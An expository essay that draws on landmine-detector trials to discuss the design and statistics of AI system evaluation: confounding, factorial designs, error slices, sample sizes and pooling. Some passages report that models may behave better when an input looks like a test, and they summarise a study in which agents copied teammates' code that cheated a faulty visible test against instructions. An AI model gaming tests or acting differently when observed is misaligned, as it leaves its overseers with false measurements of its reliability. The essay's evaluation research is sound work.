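Gaal considers human behaviour the hardest part of a minefield to reproduce, because people act differently when they know they are being tested. Some demining specialists have suggested hiding a trial from the deminers by running it in a real or imitation minefield. Gaal thinks this is hardly achievable. Most of the mines would have to lie near the surface, as real ones do, and detectors find nearly all of those, so the testers would need a very large area to learn anything. Deminers often know where the local minefields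 are and would notice something unusual. Once they learned of the trick, they could never again be sure whether they were in a test or in danger.

A language model may also respond differently when its input resembles a test, for instance because it contains a neat puzzle with four possible answers or a customer with an obviously invented name. If the model followed its rules more strictly in apparent tests, its scores would be too high, whereas deminers in a trial scored too low because they were less alert than in a minefield.

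Hiding a test from a model is much easier than hiding one from deminers, and nobody's safety depends on whether the model can tell the test from ordinary use. A company can mix test questions with ordinary ones, or rerun recorded customer requests through the model and compare the results with the model's benchmark scores.

Covert testing is harder for agents that take actions. A company can't let an agent issue real refunds in a test, and an imitation of its booking system may contain signs that it isn't real, such as an empty order history. A trial on a few real cases, with an employee approving each action, wouldn't need an imitation system, but it would take more staff time.

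Gaal firmly believes that no test can show how many mines a clearance team misses. Investigating accidents on cleared land would give only a rough estimate, but Gaal thinks it would be better than one from a test. For AI, the corresponding evidence comes from monitoring after release, which a check before deployment can't replace.

### What a small local check can establish

The main objection to local checks is that they are small, expensive and late. A deployer may be able to afford only a few dozen tests, which give a very imprecise estimate of the success rate. The checks also come after the deployer has spent money choosing a system and may not want to hear that it doesn't work.

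The objection about size is correct if the check has to produce a success rate by itself. After the November trial at Oberjettenberg, the testers tried a more realistic procedure, in which operators dug at every signal until they found its source. Digging removed the targets, so the testers could complete only seven runs. Detection rates were higher in some lanes and lower in others, although some people had expected them to be much higher. With 25 targets and a probability of detection near 0.5, a 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 wide.

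A check can be much smaller if its purpose is to confirm an existing result. Suppose earlier tests found that a system succeeds 90% of the time in conditions like the deployer's. The deployer runs 20 local tests and decides beforehand to distrust the earlier result if fewer than 15 succeed. If the tests are independent, the chance of this depends on the true local success rate:

| True local success rate | Chance of fewer than 15 successes in 20 tests |
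|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 60% | 87% |
| 50% | 98% |

The 20-test check would rarely raise a false alarm and would almost always detect a fall in the success rate to 50%. It would usually miss a fall to 80%, so a deployer with a strict requirement would still need a larger test. Even a perfect result is weak evidence of very high reliability, because a system that succeeds 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 20 tests.

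The Binghamton results show that large falls in performance do occur, and a small check would have detected that one. Out of 20 replica mines, a model with 76% recall should find about 15, and one with 24% recall about five. Karwandyar and colleagues recommend testing with 3D-printed replicas because they are cheap and safe. Rock-Torcivia reports that the model found replicas slightly easier to identify than inert mines, so a local check with replicas might be a little too optimistic.

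The amount of work depends on the kind of check. Blind trials at Benkovac took weeks, whereas deminers can do CEN's depth test with a target and the detector they already have. A company that keeps its customers' questions can draw a sample from them and will mainly need staff time to judge the answers.

Yvinec recommends starting with a rough test in ideal conditions to reject equipment that clearly doesn't work, then doing a full evaluation in varied, controlled conditions, and finally testing in operational conditions. A buyer can ask for the operational test before signing a contract, or start with a small pilot. This takes time, but finding a serious weakness after full deployment would be worse.

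Local checks can't replace earlier controlled tests, because they often show that a system fails without showing why. Gaal notes that in real minefields it is very difficult to separate the effect of vegetation from differences between detectors. Gasser notes that when AI mine detection fails, the cause may be the sensor, the algorithm or the training data, and developers need to know which. If controlled tests have shown that a drone system works well over short grass but badly over long grass, a team that gets poor results in a meadow has a likely explanation and knows what to test next.

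Results from elsewhere also reduce the number of local checks needed. Yvinec reports that some people prefer to test demining machines close to real minefields, because machines may succeed at a test centre and fail in the field. But conditions vary within a country, so this may mean testing the same machine in several places. A team that knows which conditions affect the machine can check it where those conditions change, and rely on larger trials elsewhere as long as the local results agree with them.

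## Which conditions to separate, and how finely

A deployer who draws a random sample of real tasks for a local check doesn't need a list of conditions, because the sample contains whatever users bring. The other approaches do need one, and even a predictor needs scales for rating each task. How far to trust these approaches therefore depends on whether anyone can name the important conditions in advance.

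A deployer could easily think of hundreds of conditions. A condition is worth separating if it changes performance, someone can recognise it before the system acts, and the deployer would act differently because of it.

For a metal detector, soil meets all three. The individual copy of a detector apparently doesn't, since Gaal found no significant differences between two copies of the same model in the 2003 trials, so the 2005 trial used one copy of each model. Depth greatly changes performance, but nobody knows how deep a mine lies before finding it, so a team can't pick a detector to suit each mine. It can still use a POD curve to decide how deep it can promise to clear an area.

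For the hypothetical customer-service assistant, language meets all three requirements, because a program can identify Amharic and pass the question to staff. Whether a similar question appeared in the training data may matter just as much, but the company usually can't tell. If the company requires 80% success, it doesn't need to separate questions about delivery times, where the assistant succeeds 97% of the time, from questions about opening hours, where it succeeds 99% of the time.

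### How trials separate effects

To find out whether a condition changes performance, testers have to vary it separately from everything else. Suppose they compare four detectors on the same target, using a different one each day. If one does badly, it may be a worse detector, or the temperature or electrical interference may have changed. Statisticians call this confounding. Gaal's remedy is to use all four detectors every day, in random order.

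The trial at Oberjettenberg in May 2003 confounded soil with the type and depth of the targets. Each of the four lanes had its own soil, but the testers had to use targets that were already in the ground, and these also differed between lanes. If operators found fewer mines in one lane, the cause could be the soil, the type of mine or its depth, and no later analysis could separate them. The testers had also covered one lane with blast furnace slag to imitate difficult soil. The slag contained metal fragments whose signals sometimes masked those of nearby mines, so that lane didn't show the effect of magnetic ground alone either.

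Confounding matters less when differences are very large. In a 2004 trial in Mozambique, different teams used different clearance methods. Digging with a trowel took 145 minutes per square metre, and using a metal detector and a magnet on a brush-rake took about 20. Gaal considers some of the differences between methods too large to doubt, even though the teams also differed. Smaller effects are harder to separate from differences between teams. One team using a detector and standard tools needed 55 minutes per square metre in ground with scrap metal, and another team using the same procedure needed 18 in ground almost free of it. Nobody can tell how much of that gap came from the scrap and how much from the teams.

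### Sixteen runs in place of 256

Testing every combination of four operators, four detectors, four lanes and four starts would take 256 runs. A start is a round in which each operator searches a different lane, so it records the order of the runs. Gaal based the trial designs on a plan called a Graeco-Latin square, which needs only 16 runs. The table gives the detector (alpha, beta, gamma or delta) and the start for each combination of lane and operator.

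| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C | Operator D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 1 | alpha, start 1 | delta, start 3 | beta, start 2 | gamma, start 4 |
| Lane 2 | delta, start 2 | alpha, start 4 | gamma, start 1 | beta, start 3 |
| Lane 3 | gamma, start 3 | beta, start 1 | delta, start 4 | alpha, start 2 |
| Lane 4 | beta, start 4 | gamma, start 2 | alpha, start 3 | delta, start 1 |

Every operator and every detector appears once in each lane and once in each start, and each operator uses each detector once. The analysis assumes that the effects simply add up:

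result = overall mean + lane effect + operator effect + detector effect + start effect + chance error

Over a detector's four runs, the lane, operator and start effects add up to the same total for every detector. For example, if lane 1 lowers every result by 20 percentage points, each detector's average falls by 5 points and the differences between detectors stay the same. The square therefore gives an estimate of average performance for each detector, operator, lane and start.

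It can't show how well a detector works in a given lane, because each detector has only one run there, with one operator. It also gives misleading results if a detector has trouble in only one kind of soil, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose every run finds 80% of the targets, except that delta finds only 40% in lane 1. The averages for delta, lane 1, operator B and start 3 would then be 70%, and all the others would be 80%. Operator B would wrongly look careless, and lane 1 would wrongly look hard for every detector.

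The trial of May 2003 combined and repeated squares of this kind, but the same two operators always used a given detector in a given lane. In lane 2, for example, only operators B and F used detector gamma, so a poor result for gamma there could have been due to those two operators.

The second Oberjettenberg trial, in November 2003, solved this problem with a crossover design. In the first week, four operators trained on alpha (two models from the same manufacturer) and beta and used only those, while the other four used gamma and delta. The groups swapped detectors in the second week, so all eight operators used every detector in all seven lanes, which took 224 runs. Gaal could then compare the detectors within a single lane without the operators biasing the result.

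The crossover design separated the effects of operator, detector and lane, but soil and target were still confounded in the four old lanes. Only the three new lanes, which had the same targets at the same depths, could show the effect of soil. In those lanes, the probability of detection was lowest in sand mixed with magnetite.

Testing every combination of conditions takes fewer runs when there are fewer conditions. The 2005 trial of mine detectors at Benkovac used only two soils and four operators, so it needed only 32 runs to test every combination of detector, soil and operator. Gaal recommends using few soils and types of mine but many operators, because a buyer wants a separate result for each soil and type of mine but only an average over operators.

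### Separating conditions for AI agents

AI testers can often cover every combination more easily, since they can run an agent repeatedly without tiring it, but they can still change two things at once by accident. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics tasks, separates six factors that agent evaluations commonly mix up, including the model, its tools and the material it receives at the start. To measure a tool's effect, testers hold constant the task, model, provider and the software that runs the agent. The provider matters because two companies may offer the same model but add different instructions or handle long inputs differently.

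*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested all 96 combinations of six models, four safety benchmarks and four deployment configurations. Some configurations wrapped the model in a scaffold, software that organises its work. Each scaffold had its own internal prompts, so the study could measure only the combined effect of the scaffold and its prompts. The researchers also had to discard 2,000 records because the answers came from a different model than planned. Keeping them would have mixed the effects of the test conditions with those of a change of model.

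Averaging over some conditions makes no sense. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) compared two coding agents at different settings for reasoning effort. The researchers measured the effect of the setting separately in each agent because the same setting may not mean the same thing in both.

Interactions between conditions may matter less than feared. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested 32 combinations of agent components, using a small model on a question-answering benchmark. When the researchers predicted each combination's score from the other 31, adding up the components' separate effects explained 87% of the variation. Including an effect for every pair of components lowered that figure to 75%, because 32 results were too few to estimate so many effects. This supports starting with separate effects, at least for average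 scores. A rare but serious failure could still depend on one combination.

The table lists seven conditions that the customer-service company might consider, with a comparison that isolates each one as far as possible.

| Condition | What to compare | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The same questions in English and in a careful Amharic translation | Send some languages to staff |
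| Input length | The same question with a short and a long order history | Shorten or split long inputs |
| Tools | The same tasks with and without the order database | Add, repair or remove a tool |
| Permissions | The same requests when the agent can issue refunds and when it can only propose them | Require approval for refunds |
| User skill | The same problems, assigned at random to new and experienced users | Offer training or a guided form |
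| Checkability of the result | Similar answers with and without a record that staff can check them against | Use the assistant only where staff can check it |
| Working alone or in a team | The same task with and without other agents' work in view | Restrict what agents share |

Permissions affect how much damage a mistake does, and checkability affects how many mistakes staff catch, even if neither changes how often the assistant makes them. The company should therefore measure how well the assistant, its users and its controls perform together.

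User skill is the hardest of the seven conditions to test with ordinary records. Experienced users may ask clearer questions but may also bring harder problems, so comparing their success rates with other users' confounds skill with difficulty. Random assignment solves this, but the company then needs a sign of skill that it can see before the assistant answers, such as time since registration.

### A condition that solo tests miss

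Companies often test agents one at a time, even if the agents will later work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this can badly mislead the companies. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade code written just to pass it. An honest agent could still submit correct code, or stop and report the faulty test.

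When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, only 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

"Working in a team" is nevertheless too broad a name for this condition. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated, but their instructions also contained a sentence, missing from the solo ones, that said code passing the visible tests is accepted. Vaid tested the two factors separately. Thirty of 68 single agents who received the sentence cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it. In teams of 256 with an empty record, two of 159 agents cheated, so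 large teams didn't cause cheating by themselves either.

The important factor was what the agents read. A company can look for such a sentence before deployment and can control what goes into a shared record. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

The effect also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are strong evidence that a shared record can change behaviour, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

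### Describing where an AI system should work

A written operational design domain (ODD) can help a company draw up its list of conditions. Khlaaf proposed extending ODDs from automated driving to AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task at once, and compared this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular design of aircraft rather than aircraft in general.

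Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem can arise, protected characteristics such as age or language, and the assets at risk. An assessor works through combinations of these and writes down what could go wrong. For example, a classifier might miss skin cancer in people with darker skin because its training data represented them poorly.

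This is a good way to think of conditions, but not every category is a condition. Patients' skin colour is one, because a tester can vary it and a clinic can see it before using the classifier. The "assets at risk" category instead describes the consequences of a failure. Khlaaf also leaves the likelihood of each hazard to later work, so a deployer still needs tests to find out which hazards matter.

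Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, proposed a more detailed description for a single deployed agent. It covers four things:

- how independently the agent works, in five tiers, from making suggestions to acting without approval
- its ODD, which includes the use case, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure
- which of twelve classes of action it may take, from reading records to moving funds and creating other agents
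- the controls around it, such as spending limits and approval steps

Some conditions depend on what people actually do. In the middle tier, a person approves every important action. If the logs show that this person approves everything without really looking, Hsu and colleagues would move the agent up a tier, whatever its settings. Testers who relied on the settings would assume that a person was checking the agent's important actions when that was hardly happening.

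Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible use cases. With the five tiers, these already make 260 combinations, but a bank needs to describe only the agents it uses. The description is less helpful for finding differences within a use case. An agent that screens fraud alerts may do well on card payments and badly on international transfers, and the bank would test for this difference only if it already suspected one.

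### When to stop subdividing

Wiesbrock suggests dividing cells until the failure rate is probably the same for all the cases in each one. If a train's obstacle detector misses more people in fog than in rain, "bad weather" is too broad a cell. Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and advises them to divide the cells as finely as they can.

Gaal's advice to use few soils and targets is nearly the opposite, but the two have different purposes. Wiesbrock estimates one average from randomly drawn test cases, and the number of tests needed doesn't grow with the number of cells. Gaal wants a result for every soil and mine, so each extra soil or mine leaves fewer tests for the others.

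A deployer that wants separate results can stop dividing conditions when a further division would not change its decisions. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 50% of questions in Amharic overall, but on 85% of those about opening hours and 35% of those about refunds. A company that requires 80% could let the assistant answer questions about opening hours, so the division is useful. If the rates were 55% and 48%, Wiesbrock's rule would still require a division, but the company would send both kinds of question to staff anyway.

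### Searching for hidden weak groups

Researchers have developed methods for finding weak groups that nobody thought to list. They call such a group an error slice. The simplest methods search the labels on test items and combinations of those labels, such as long questions about refunds. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that this works only if someone has recorded the right labels. Other methods represent each item as an embedding and look for places where errors cluster. Someone then has to work out what the items in a cluster have in common.

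In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this work for a system that detects toxic comments. A human annotator mainly labelled errors that their program could not confidently place inside or outside a group. For several groups, this gave competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels. People had already defined the groups, so the study is better evidence that the method saves labour than that it finds unsuspected weaknesses.

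A search can also stop at a group that is too broad. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that does badly on men with blond hair. That group may contain separate problems, such as one with young men and another with men who have rosy cheeks. A developer who collects more pictures of blond men in general might solve only one of those problems.

The bigger danger is finding groups that are weak only by chance. Suppose an assistant succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of question, and a program examines 200 separate groups of 20 questions. On average, about nine groups will score 75% or less. Each may seem to have an explanation, because people are good at finding something that 20 questions share. If the company then tests those nine groups on 20 new questions each, it should expect fewer than one to score that low again. A group with a true success rate of 50% would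 almost certainly score that low both times.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) accepts searches as a way to find suspected weaknesses, provided testers keep the search separate from the later check. It also discusses statistical safeguards. The program SliceFinder gives the search a limited budget for false alarms, which shrinks with each comparison and grows with each convincing discovery. Another safeguard is to add decoys, artificial groups with no real weakness. If the search flags decoys about as often as real groups, its findings are not evidence of real weaknesses.

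### Published results for every item

An outside researcher with no new questions to test can still use results from other models to help check a suspected weakness. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish each test item with the test conditions, the model's response and the score. The researchers built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. AIMS's *measurement db*, a similar collection at Stanford University, holds 92.1 million responses to items from 270 benchmarks.

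Suppose a company suspects that its model is weak on questions about dates. If many other models also do badly on the same questions, chance is a less likely explanation. The company can read the questions to see whether they are hard or the answer key is wrong. It needs results for each question to do this, because overall scores don't show which questions the models got wrong.

Combining results from different sources can introduce new confounding. If one laboratory gave its model worked examples and another did not, a difference in scores may come from the examples. OpenEval therefore stores the original question separately from the exact input the model received, along with the model's settings. Public collections are still of limited use for conditions their benchmarks don't cover, such as a company's own forms or customers.

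### Where the comparison with soil fails

Soil has measurable physical properties, and people can explain how these affect a detector. In Gaal's measurements, the sand with magnetite at Oberjettenberg magnetised about 20 times as strongly as the bauxite from Obrovac. But the bauxite's magnetisation changed about four times as much with frequency, and some detectors respond more to that change than to the strength of the magnetisation. Such measurements help a team match an unfamiliar soil to one from a trial.

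For many AI failures, nobody knows of a measurable property that predicts how often they will occur. A company can measure an input's length or its resemblance to a benchmark question, but no established theory turns these measurements into a failure rate. Vaid's agents cheated far more often after reading one ordinary sentence about acceptance, and no known measurement of the instructions would have identified that sentence as the cause. The demand levels developed by Zhou and colleagues come closest to such a property, but they don't account for a question's language or small changes in wording.

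Interpolation is also riskier for AI assistants than for detectors. If a detector works in two soils, physics gives some reason to expect that it will work in a soil whose magnetic properties lie between them. An assistant that works on inputs of 1,000 and 10,000 words will probably work on inputs of 5,000. But success in English and French is weak evidence that it will work in Amharic, because languages don't lie along a single scale of difficulty that applies to every model.

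A deployer should therefore have less confidence in a list of conditions for an AI system than a deminer has in a list of soils. It makes sense to test separately the conditions that seem most likely to affect performance, and to reserve some of the tests for a random sample of real tasks. If the deployer keeps the full input and result for each sampled task, it can search them for groups of tasks that the system handles poorly, then test any suspected group on new cases.

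## How many tests each condition needs

Each condition that a deployer separates needs its own tests, and a few tests are weaker evidence than most people expect. Suppose the customer-service company tests its assistant on ten questions in French, and it answers all ten correctly. An assistant that succeeds only 80% of the time would still have an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

### What ten tests can show

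A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with a result. Gaal calculates it with an exact method based on the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in a fixed number of independent tests. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the true success rate that would produce a result this good or better 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate that would produce a result this bad or worse 2.5% of the time.

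With ten successes in ten tests, the lower limit L satisfies:

L^10 = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

The upper limit is 1, because an assistant that always succeeds would also get a perfect score. The company can therefore say only that the assistant's success rate in French is probably above 69%. *Ground Penetrating Radar, 2nd Edition* makes the same point about detectors, using the example of a detector that finds ten mines out of ten.

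Yvinec gives intervals for a worse result, in which operators find 20% of the targets. The interval is 0.01–0.72 with five targets and 0.03–0.56 with ten. Even with twice as many targets, the interval covers more than half of the range from 0 to 1.

The 95% means that if testers repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the test itself.

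For planning, Gaal approximates the margin of error as 1/√n when the success rate is near 0.5. A hundred tests give a margin of about 10 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many tests. The usual approximation for other rates, p ± 2√(p(1 − p)/(n − 1)), fails for perfect scores because it gives even ten out of ten a margin of zero, so small tests need the exact method.

False alarms need a different calculation because their number has no fixed maximum. Gaal assumes they follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events scattered at random. If operators search 30 square metres without a false alarm, the upper 95% limit on the false alarm rate is ln(40)/30, or about 0.12 per square metre. A team that clears 1,000 square metres of similar ground could still have over 100 false alarms.

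### Tests without a failure

A deployer who has to decide whether a system is good enough usually cares only about the lower limit, so the whole 5% risk can go on that side. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is p^n. To show a success rate of at least p with 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

p^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(p)

A success rate of 0.90 requires 29 tests without a failure, 0.95 requires 59, and 0.99 requires 299. For high success rates, the number of tests required is roughly 3 divided by the permitted failure rate.

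Gasser and Thomas (2000), in *The Problem of Evaluating the Performance of Landmine Detection Systems*, applied the same reasoning to the United Nations' standard of clearing 99.6% of mines. They asked for a confidence level equal to the detection rate. To show a 99.6% rate with 99.6% confidence, a trial would have to find 1,378 mines and miss none, which they call completely unrealistic. Even 95% confidence would take 748 mines with none missed. Finding 22 mines out of 22 gives 90% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90%, but only about 8% confidence that it is at least 99.6%.

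A test that permits no failures will also reject many good systems. A system with a true success rate of 0.99 has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 tests without a failure, although it fails five times less often than the 0.95 standard allows. Quality engineers call the risk of rejecting a good product the producer's risk, and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Permitting one or two failures lowers the producer's risk without raising the consumer's, but it takes more tests:

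| Success rate to show, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure permitted | Two failures permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 tests | 46 tests | 61 tests |
| 0.95 | 59 tests | 93 tests | 124 tests |
| 0.99 | 299 tests | 473 tests | 628 tests |

A system with a true success rate of 0.99 would pass the 93-test version of the 0.95 standard 76% of the time and the 124-test version 87% of the time. The longer version is worth using if the 31 extra tests take little effort and rejecting a good system would have serious consequences.

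### What sixty cells cost

If the company separates five languages, three input lengths and four kinds of task, it has 60 cells. Showing a success rate of 0.99 in every cell takes 299 tests per cell, or 17,940 in total, and all of them must succeed. A rate of 0.90 would take 29 tests per cell, or 1,740 in total, and the 0.80 that the company requires takes 14 per cell, or 840 in total.

Even with 17,940 tests, the company can pass cells that should fail and fail cells that should pass. If the true rate in every cell were 0.99, the lowest the standard allows, each cell would have a 5% chance of passing, and about three of the 60 would pass by luck. If the true rates were slightly lower, about three would still pass, and the company would add them to its performance envelope by mistake. If the true rate were 0.999 everywhere, about 15 cells would fail the test, even though the system's failure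 rate would be a tenth of what the standard allows.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest protection against lucky passes. It divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of cells, so the chance that at least one unsatisfactory cell passes stays below 5%. Each cell would then need 706 tests without a failure, for a total of 42,360 across the programme.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of approvals that are wrong, so the test for each cell can be easier if many cells pass. If 20 of the 60 cells pass, each cell's result must have had at most a 1.7% chance (20/60 × 5%) of occurring if its true rate were 0.99. That takes 408 failure-free tests per cell, and on average no more than one of the 20 approvals would be a mistake. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied this correction to its main comparisons. It left the rest uncorrected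 and labelled them exploratory, meaning that readers should treat them as leads for further testing.

Whether the company needs a correction depends on who will rely on the result. A customer who writes only short French questions about deliveries cares about one cell, and the number of other cells doesn't change a 5% risk for that customer. A company that publishes a list of 60 approved uses, any of which could do serious harm, has reason to use the stricter correction.

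For the July 2003 trial at Benkovac, restricting the analysis to PMA-2 mines in Obrovac soil reduced the number of chances to find a target by a factor of 18.3. The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so Gaal's intervals were about 4.3 times wider. A margin of 2 percentage points on the overall result would grow to almost 9. The difference between detector Y and the others was large enough to see despite the wider intervals, but a moderate difference might have been missed.

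Some conditions need far fewer tests than these figures suggest. Yvinec says that factors with partly random effects need many repetitions, while a few experiments are enough for more deterministic ones. If the assistant's order database rejects every request above a certain length, three long requests will probably reveal the problem.

### Why repeated runs add less information

These counts assume that each test is independent of the others. Gasser and Thomas describe a case, for another purpose, that shows what can go wrong when tests are not independent. Some minimum-metal mines come with a steel disc that makes them easy to detect, but whoever lays the mine can leave the disc out. Suppose a detector finds every mine with a disc and none without, and four mines in a crate of 1,000 have no disc. A random sample of 20 mines has a 92% chance of containing only mines with discs. If it does,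 testing the detector 50 times on each mine would give 1,000 detections and no misses, but would provide no more information about the rest of the crate than testing each mine once.

The results of repeated runs of an AI system on the same task are usually correlated, but not perfectly. The correlation ρ between two runs is 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task has the same chance of success. If a quarter of the tasks always succeed, a quarter always fail, and the rest succeed half the time, ρ is 0.5.

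If testers run each of k tasks m times, the results carry as much information about new tasks as this number of independent runs:

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Fifty tasks run ten times each make 500 runs. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives an effective sample size of 500/5.5, or about 91. A margin of error calculated from 500 runs would be less than half as wide as it should be. Running each task 100 times would raise the effective sample size only to 99, and further repetitions could never raise it above 100. Running 500 different tasks once each would give the full 500.

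New tasks usually cost more than new runs, though, because someone has to write them and check the answers. For a fixed budget, the most informative number of runs per task is:

m = √((cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a new task costs nine times as much as a run and the correlation is 0.5, the best number of runs per task is three. If a new task costs 100 times as much, it is ten.

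An evaluator can estimate the correlation from a small pilot. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks for language models. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about simple tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, while the logic questions differed less from one another. For the table problems, an evaluator gains more from new questions than from repeated runs. Repeated runs help more on the logic questions, because more of the variation occurs within each question.

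*Experiment design for measuring the probability of detection in remote sensing* (Torrione, Collins and Morton, 2014) considers the same choice in a test lane, where testers must decide how many objects to bury and how many passes to make over each. Gaal's intervals treat every pass over a mine as a separate observation, although different operators searched the same buried mines. A mine lying at an awkward angle could lower every operator's result. The intervals are therefore probably somewhat too narrow as a guide to other mines, but this matters less for comparing detectors, because all of them were tested on the same mines.

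Results from the same operator are also related, since a careless operator may miss mines in every lane. In the 2005 trial at Benkovac, which used practised deminers, Gaal found no significant differences between operators. Gaal recommends practised deminers mainly because they resemble the people who will use the detector, but using them also lets testers learn more from each run.

### What a missing run costs

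Fractional designs such as the Graeco-Latin square need fewer tests because they run only a balanced selection of combinations. Yvinec shows how easily bad weather or lack of time can upset the balance. Yvinec's example has three detector models, each with four operators trained to use it. Every operator searches each of six lanes once, for a total of 72 runs.

Suppose operator G's run in lane 6 is missing. That lane then has results from only three of the four operators for G's detector. To restore the balance, the testers could discard G's other five runs. But the other two detectors would still have four operators each, so the testers would also have to discard all six runs by one operator of each. In total, they would discard 17 runs, almost a quarter of the data, because of one missing run.

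Instead of throwing away 17 good runs, testers can keep all 71 and use a statistical model to adjust for the missing one. The adjustment assumes that the effects of operator, lane and detector add up, which will be wrong if G was unusually bad in lane 6 in particular. With only one run missing, that error is likely to do less damage than discarding the 17 runs. Testers can avoid the problem by leaving a spare day in the schedule for missed runs.

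An AI evaluator can usually repeat a missing run within minutes if the same model version is still available. Missing runs are a bigger problem when the reason they are missing is related to the result. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, fails ten and runs out of time on ten. Dropping the unfinished runs gives a success rate of 89%, but for a customer who needed an answer, the rate was 80%. If the unfinished tasks all had long inputs, dropping them would also remove most of the evidence about that condition.

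### Borrowing results from other cells

An evaluator with only a few tests in each cell can make the estimates more precise by pooling, which means letting the results in other cells influence the estimate for this one. Suppose an assistant succeeds in about 90% of tests across most cells, and the evaluator gives this experience the weight of 100 earlier tests with 90 successes. In a new cell, the assistant succeeds in seven tests out of ten. The pooled estimate is:

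(7 + 90)/(10 + 100) = 0.88

If the cell is an ordinary one that had bad luck, 0.88 is a much better estimate than 0.70. But if the assistant succeeds in only four tests out of ten, the same calculation gives 94/110, or 0.85, and a company that requires 80% would approve the cell. At a true rate of 0.90, four or fewer successes in ten tests would occur less than once in 6,000 times. The cell's own 95% interval, 0.12–0.74, excludes the pooled estimate. The cell is almost certainly different from the others, and pooling has hidden the difference.

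Evaluators can estimate from the data how strongly to pool. Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, which they tested on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Such a model starts with the log-odds of success, as Gaal's POD curves do, and adds an effect for each question. It assumes that these effects follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. An evaluator can give each cell an effect in the same way. If the cells differ a lot, the curve is wide and each cell's own results count for more. With a weight of four earlier tests instead of 100, a cell with four successes in ten tests would have an estimated success rate of 0.54.

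A mixed model helps least in the most dangerous case, where one cell is much worse than 59 others that are nearly alike. The model may estimate that cells vary little and pull the bad cell's estimate towards the rest. NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages, and says they give narrower intervals when well specified. They also offer some ways to check the assumptions. One simple check is to compare each cell's raw count with the model's prediction and run more tests wherever the count would be very unlikely under the model.

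The choice of statistical model can also change how convincing a result looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers, and tested whether the best-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct more often than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If there were no real difference, a gap as large as the one the researchers found would have had a 4.6% chance of arising when they compared averages for each paper, and a chance below 0.1% when they used a mixed model of the individual criticisms. They attribute this to the mixed model's greater statistical power, which is plausible because it uses more detail. Still, the finding looks borderline in one analysis and almost certain in the other, so evaluators should choose their main analysis before they see the data.

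Pooling is safer when the evaluator wants to know how much success rates vary than when a decision depends on one cell. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) models the spread of success rates across tasks with a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. It uses this mixture to estimate the chance that at least one of several attempts at a task succeeds. Estimates from five runs per task closely followed a reference based on 80. The paper also treats prompt templates as if they were tasks, to estimate how sensitive a system is to wording.

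This is a large saving, but five runs are still too few to approve a particular task or template. If a system succeeds in all five, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends down to 48%. An evaluator could learn from such a study that about one template in ten works badly without learning which ones.

### Spending tests where the answer is in doubt

Not every cell needs the same number of tests. If a cell must pass 299 tests without a failure, the tester can stop at the first failure. A cell with a true success rate of 0.90 will first fail on the tenth test, on average. Suppose 40 of the company's 60 cells have this rate and the other 20 have a true rate of 0.999. Stopping at the first failure reduces the expected number of tests from 17,940 to about 5,600, without making any cell more likely to pass.

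But the company learns little about the weak cells. A cell that fails on its tenth test might have a true success rate of 60% or 98%, and the company would need more tests to decide whether the cell is worth improving.

Continuing after a disappointing result, however, raises the risk of wrongly approving a system. Suppose a tester plans 59 failure-free tests to show a rate of 0.95, gets one failure, and extends to 93 tests because the table allows one failure at that number. The system has then had two chances to pass, and the risk of approving one with a true rate of exactly 0.95 rises from 5% to about 7.5%. More extensions would raise it further. Sequential methods let testers look at results as they arrive, but set stricter limits in advance to compensate.

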